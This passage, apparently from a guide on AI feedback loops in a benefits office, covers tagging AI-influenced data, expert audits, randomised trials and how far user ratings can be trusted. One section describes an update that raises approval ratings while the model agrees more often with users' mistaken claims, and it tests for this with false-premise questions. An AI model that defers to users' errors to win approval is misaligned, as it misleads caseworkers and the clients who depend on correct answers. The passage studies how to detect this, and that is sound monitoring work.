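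The benefits office would face the same problem if its assistant predicted which applications the agency would refuse. A caseworker may spend less time collecting documents for an application that seems hopeless, and the agency may then refuse it because documents are missing.

### Detection methods

An office can start by tagging data that AI has influenced. The log already shows whether a caseworker saw an answer and copied it, so a program can label each decision and case note as "no AI output shown", "AI output shown", "AI text copied" or "unknown". The tag has to stay with the data when someone copies the data into a training set or a searchable collection. The office can then keep tagged notes out of the assistant's sources and check whether AI has influenced a growing share of the training labels.

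Tags show where a loop could exist, but not whether the data are wrong. They also miss advice from a chatbot on a caseworker's own phone, and errors she learned from an AI system and now repeats from memory. A poster by Colacci (2025), *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing outcomes a clinical model may have influenced could reduce contamination when hospitals retrain it. But if staff act on every high-risk prediction, excluding all tagged data will leave few high-risk patients in the records.

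Independently labelled samples can show whether the acceptance labels are wrong. Experts should write down their own answer to each question before they see the assistant's answer or the caseworker's decision, because either could influence them. If they find 92 per cent of the assistant's answers right and the acceptance labels show 98.8 per cent, the office knows it can't use those labels for testing or training. It should keep the expert-labelled samples out of the training data and draw new ones regularly, because rules and questions change.

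Randomly withholding the assistant's answer, as in the previous section, shows whether seeing the answer changes what happens to clients. But it can't detect errors that caseworkers have already learned from the assistant, because they will make those errors whether or not they see its answer.

To include such effects, the office has to randomise people or teams instead of cases, preferably before they start using the assistant. Van Amsterdam and colleagues likewise recommend giving randomly selected caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have access. If a trial isn't possible, comparing outcomes before and after the launch is a weaker alternative, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

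Comparing users by length of exposure can reveal learned errors more cheaply. Suppose 40 new caseworkers and 40 who have used the assistant for a year answer the same 20 questions without it. The assistant gets ten of the questions right and ten wrong:

| | New | One year of use |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: caseworker also right | 70% | 80% |
| Assistant wrong: caseworker right | 65% | 50% |
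| Assistant wrong: caseworker makes the same error | 15% | 35% |
| Assistant wrong: caseworker makes a different error | 20% | 15% |

The experienced users do better on questions the assistant gets right and worse on those it gets wrong, and they make its specific errors more than twice as often. Ordinary experience wouldn't easily explain this pattern, since it should help with both sets of questions. But the two groups may have had different training, so it is better to test the same people before they start using the assistant and again after six months. A control group that starts later would help separate the assistant's effect from the effects of other changes.

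After each update, the office should also check whether approval and accuracy are moving apart. For this it needs questions with known answers, asked once neutrally and once with a mistaken suggestion such as "I think the limit is still $3,380." An update could produce these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, as a share of ratings | 80% | 88% |
| Right answers in a random audit of 400 | 92% | 89% |
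| Agrees with the user's mistake, out of 200 test questions | 10% | 25% |

The fall in audited accuracy could be due to chance. The rise in agreement is much clearer (15 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 22) because every test question targets the suspected fault. If the model still answers the neutral versions correctly, the problem is deference to users rather than missing information.

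If the provider still offers the old version, the office can run both versions on the same questions to confirm that the update caused the change. It won't know whether training on ratings was responsible, because only the provider knows what else changed in the update. The office can delay the update or go back to the old version without knowing this.

### When user feedback is informative

User feedback also improves systems, and operators who ignored it would lose easily collected information. OpenAI still finds ratings useful in many cases, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, optimising for human preferences made the model less sycophantic on most questions, where the reward favoured correction. Users also notice some problems that AI judges miss.

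The benefits office can measure how informative each kind of feedback is by checking how often it coincides with a real error. The figures for accepted and overridden answers come from its audit of 400, and the last row supposes that experts confirm 18 of the week's 24 reports:

| What the caseworker did | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 7.5% (27 of 360) |
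| Overrode it | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Reported an error | 75% (18 of 24) |

With 8 per cent of answers wrong, neither an acceptance nor an override is strong evidence of whether an answer was right, so it would be a mistake to train a model to avoid every overridden answer. A report is much stronger evidence, probably because a caseworker who takes the trouble to file one usually has a specific error in mind.

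Feedback is also more useful when people can see whether an answer worked. A programmer finds out quickly if code fails to run, but caseworkers often never learn whether an answer was right. The user is the best judge of some things, such as whether a letter has the tone she wanted. The office can safely use ratings to improve the style of letters, provided it checks that the facts stay correct.

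For factual answers, the office should have experts confirm reported errors before anyone uses them for training. It should also add the errors that experts find in random samples, because otherwise the training data will contain only mistakes that caseworkers can already catch.
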